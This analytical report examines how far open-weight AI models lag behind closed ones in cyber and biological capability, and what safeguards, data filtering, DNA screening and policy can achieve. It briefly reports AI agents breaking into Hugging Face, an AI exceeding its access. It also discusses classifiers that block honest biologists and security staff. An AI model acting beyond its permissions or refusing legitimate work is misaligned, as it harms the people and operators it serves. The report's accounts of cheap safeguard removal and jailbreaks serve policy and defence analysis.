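AISI estimated in February that the length of security task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Dividing the lag by the doubling time converts months into ability:

4 / 4.7 ≈ 0.9 doublings, and 7 / 4.7 ≈ 1.5 doublings

The best closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models (2^0.85 and 2^1.49). If a closed model could reliably do work that takes an expert ten hours, an open model could do work that takes an expert 3.5 to 5.5 hours. This calculation assumes steady progress. After a jump like April's, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in ability.

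Even a modest difference in capability can decide whether a long attack succeeds. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Open models are also cheap, so an attacker can afford more attempts. At list prices, AISI estimated that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it can't do one of the required steps.

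Few individuals own the servers needed to run the largest open models, though anyone can rent them. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

### RAND's test in biology

RAND tested several open-weight models in biology in 2026. Steph Guerra, who led the work, says in an interview with RAND that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. Her team found that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was easy and cheap enough for many capable actors to do.

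Benchmark results support her first finding. The best open models of November 2026 scored about as well on SecureBio's biology tests as GPT-5.5 had in April, so the lag in biology may be similar to the lag in computer security. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, even with its safeguards intact, answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

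RAND's test did not measure uplift, and Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack.

The Active Site trial gives some indication of how much unguarded models help beginners, because Active Site had turned off the classifiers on the models its participants used. Those models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. By April 2026, anyone could download a model at least roughly as capable, since Kimi K2.6 scored higher on general capability than o3, one of the models in the trial. This is mildly reassuring about novices, but it is not evidence about trained biologists, and open models will soon match the 2026 models that no laboratory trial has tested.

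### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in a model's weights. A developer who plans to publish the weights can instead filter the training data, using software to discard documents on hazardous subjects before training. If a user later removes the model's refusals, it will answer questions on those subjects, but its weights will contain less hazardous knowledge. Casper recommends filtering out much of the research related to biological hazards.

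A user can still supply the missing knowledge by training the model further or giving it the relevant papers. The user has to know which papers matter, which is much easier for an expert, so filtering protects better against novices than against the trained people who now worry developers most.

Filters also make mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 of 10 million scientific papers are hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly discards 1% of the rest. It would leave 500 hazardous papers in the training data and discard about 100,000 harmless ones. Losing the harmless papers would make the model a little worse at biology for every user, though it would not cause refusals. If the remaining 500 hazardous papers covered the same material as the 9,500 that were removed, the model might still learn much of what the developer wanted to keep out.

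Even a perfect filter would make a model less useful for legitimate virology, because that work overlaps with harmful virology. A company with a closed model could partly avoid this by training two versions and giving only vetted scientists access to the unfiltered one.

Filtering training data is much less promising in computer security. The skills needed to find and exploit flaws are largely those of a good programmer, and a developer can't leave programming out of a model it wants to sell to programmers. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't change models that people have already downloaded. An attacker would need only one capable open model trained without a filter.

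### Is jailbreak defence soon pointless?

On the pessimistic view, a developer that spends heavily on classifiers and frustrates honest biologists delays an attacker by at most six months, until an open model offers the same help. The delay is shorter if someone finds a jailbreak sooner. Casper expects any harmful capability that AI can have to spread widely eventually.

AISI draws a more hopeful conclusion from its figures. It treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. If every new level of ability appears first in a well-guarded closed model and six months later in an open one, attackers will always be six months behind the best closed models.

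How much that helps depends on what defenders get done in those months. The example below uses invented rates to illustrate how many machines with a known weakness would still be exposed when a comparable open model appeared.

| Share of exposed machines repaired each month | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |

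An organisation that repairs half its unrepaired machines each month has almost finished within four months. One that repairs 5% is nearly as exposed after seven months as it was at the start, so the safeguards have helped it very little. The table covers only one set of flaws, and the next closed model may find more.

The lag also helps only if defenders get the new abilities before attackers do. A classifier that blocks a hospital's security staff delays defenders as well as attackers.

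In biology, half a year is too short for most of the work defenders need to do, such as passing laws or building laboratories. But physical obstacles still slow an attacker after the information becomes available, and the possible harm is much greater than in computer security, so even a small reduction in the chance of an attack is valuable.

The pessimists are right that jailbreak defence can't contain an ability for long, but each delay is useful if someone uses the time to prepare. A government that relied on model safeguards and neglected everything else would accept the burden on honest users and still be unprepared when the open models arrived.

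The lag also depends on decisions by developers and governments. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for clear thresholds for open release, stronger safeguards and more resilient societies. If developers kept the most dangerous models closed, safeguards would protect for longer. That would also have drawbacks, because open models let people keep their data private, adapt a system to their own needs and study how it works, and AISI uses them in some of its own safety research. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which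 is faster than a hospital can adapt.

### Repairing software

The obvious way to use the time is to find and repair software flaws with the help of the best closed models, but the repairs also have to reach users quickly. In a result that Epoch published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update.

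An attacker can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so the attacker's model doesn't need to be good enough to discover it. If defenders use a closed model to repair thousands of flaws, the published fixes also help attackers who have cheaper open models. People who install the updates promptly become safer, but those who don't may be in more danger than before. Software makers can help by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

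### RAND's four lines of defence

On 18 August, RAND (2026) published a strategy against the worst biological events, meaning those at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has about 7 million confirmed deaths. Its lead author, Guerra, compares that scale with the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. She expects a capable attacker to get around any one measure, so the strategy combines nine measures, grouped into four lines of defence, to place obstacles along the whole path from information to release.

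The first is to control access to information, through model safeguards and programmes that give vetted users more than the public gets. RAND wants developers to define precisely who counts as a legitimate user and give those people the most powerful tools. Research on human genomes already works similarly, with scientists applying for access to sensitive data. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access in September 2026. OpenAI already had a similar programme for biodefence.

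Vetted access does the most to turn the lag into an advantage for defenders, because it lets vaccine researchers use a capability months before an attacker can download a model that has it. Vetting can fail, however, because an institution can conceal the purpose of its work, as the Soviet weapons programme did.

The second approach is to control materials, especially synthetic DNA. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern and check that the customer is legitimate before shipping. Screening works the same way whether the buyer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook, so it doesn't become obsolete when open models catch up with closed ones.

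A buyer may be able to find a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking the US government to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for suppliers and for makers of DNA synthesis machines. Hindustan Times reports that Congress hasn't yet passed such a law. The letter calls screening one of the least disruptive measures available. AI developers may also find this law easier to support than limits on their own releases, because it would apply to other companies.

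CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists won't be enough if novel organisms become easy to design, since a new sequence may not resemble anything on them. CSIS considers such design well beyond current AI systems but possibly closer than it seems. Efforts to widen the lists are at an early stage and could fall behind. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) proposes that suppliers also check records of a sequence's origin before making it. Those records would be missing or easy to falsify if the designer worked alone with an open model.

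The third line is early detection. If cases of a new disease double every five days, health officials who notice it 20 days sooner face one-sixteenth as many cases. Early detection also helps against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for US investment in AI-based disease surveillance and diagnostics, and in medical countermeasures.

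The fourth line is to respond quickly and identify the attacker. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone individual but won't slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Such a state might be deterred if it expected others to detect an attack early and trace it. Deterrence does little to stop people who expect to die or want to be known for the attack, so it adds to the first two lines but doesn't replace them.

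RAND's strategy doesn't depend on exactly how far open models lag behind closed ones. If open models caught up completely, the first line would lose most of its value, but the other three would keep theirs. Those three also take the longest to build, which is the best reason to start on them while closed models are still ahead.

### The British laboratory and the American order

In autumn 2026, the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. The lab is meant to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, and Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and aims to give the lab trusted access to its models.

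Nobody has published laboratory trials of trained biologists working with 2026 models. A government laboratory with this kind of access could run them, but up to two-thirds of the money would come from companies whose products it may have to judge. This conflict of interest matters little for vaccine research, but more for any finding that could delay a product's release.

The US government has concentrated on computer security. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The order also requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and for deciding when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Ten days after the order, before the framework was finished, the government used export rules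 to suspend Fable 5.

According to The Next Web, the framework doesn't yet cover open models. This is a serious gap, because a review before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Closing it would be difficult because the open models that AISI and CAISI tested in July came from Chinese companies, which have little reason to submit to a voluntary American review. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model became available to download.

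Developers of open models rarely do this testing themselves. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four standards they propose for models that users can alter, and most met none.

Homeland Security News Wire suggests that governments could also regulate the companies that host open models for paying customers. These companies can install classifiers and monitor accounts much as a closed developer does. Regulation would restore some protection against people who can't run a large model themselves, but not against a group with the equipment to run one.

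### Forecasts for the coming years

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming that language models matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical problems. It fell to 0.4% when also assuming compulsory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models. If these risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3%, 14% and 4% respectively.

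On these figures, the two measures together would remove more than nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. Most of the experts had not expected models to reach that level before 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that o3 already had. The best open models now outscore o3 on virology questions. Safeguards on closed models can't limit how people use open ones, so more of the reduction in risk would have to come from screening than the experts may have assumed.

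The percentages are judgements about an event with almost no precedents, and the institute's forecasters misjudged even the outcome of the Active Site trial. Their view that safeguards and screening would greatly reduce the risk is probably more useful than the exact figures.

Casper and colleagues published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* on 15 October. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack by cyber, biological or chemical means might happen, and two hypothetical scenarios. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he and his co-authors count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from definitions in AI laws.

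Casper expects the model behind the first such event to be either open-weight or closed but poorly safeguarded. He considers the combined protections on the best closed models strong but imperfect. An attack planned with one of those models would count against his prediction. He also says the trends suggest a credible risk "within months, or a year or two, if not now". This claim is too vague to test, because a risk can be credible even if nothing happens.

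Under this definition, the first major event seems more likely to be a cyberattack than an epidemic. A single intrusion into a large company can cause $1 billion in damage without hurting anyone, and models have already completed simulated intrusions from start to finish. Investigators may have trouble establishing which model the attackers used. The developer of a closed model can search its records for the conversations, but an open model running on a private computer leaves records only on that computer, and the attacker can delete them.
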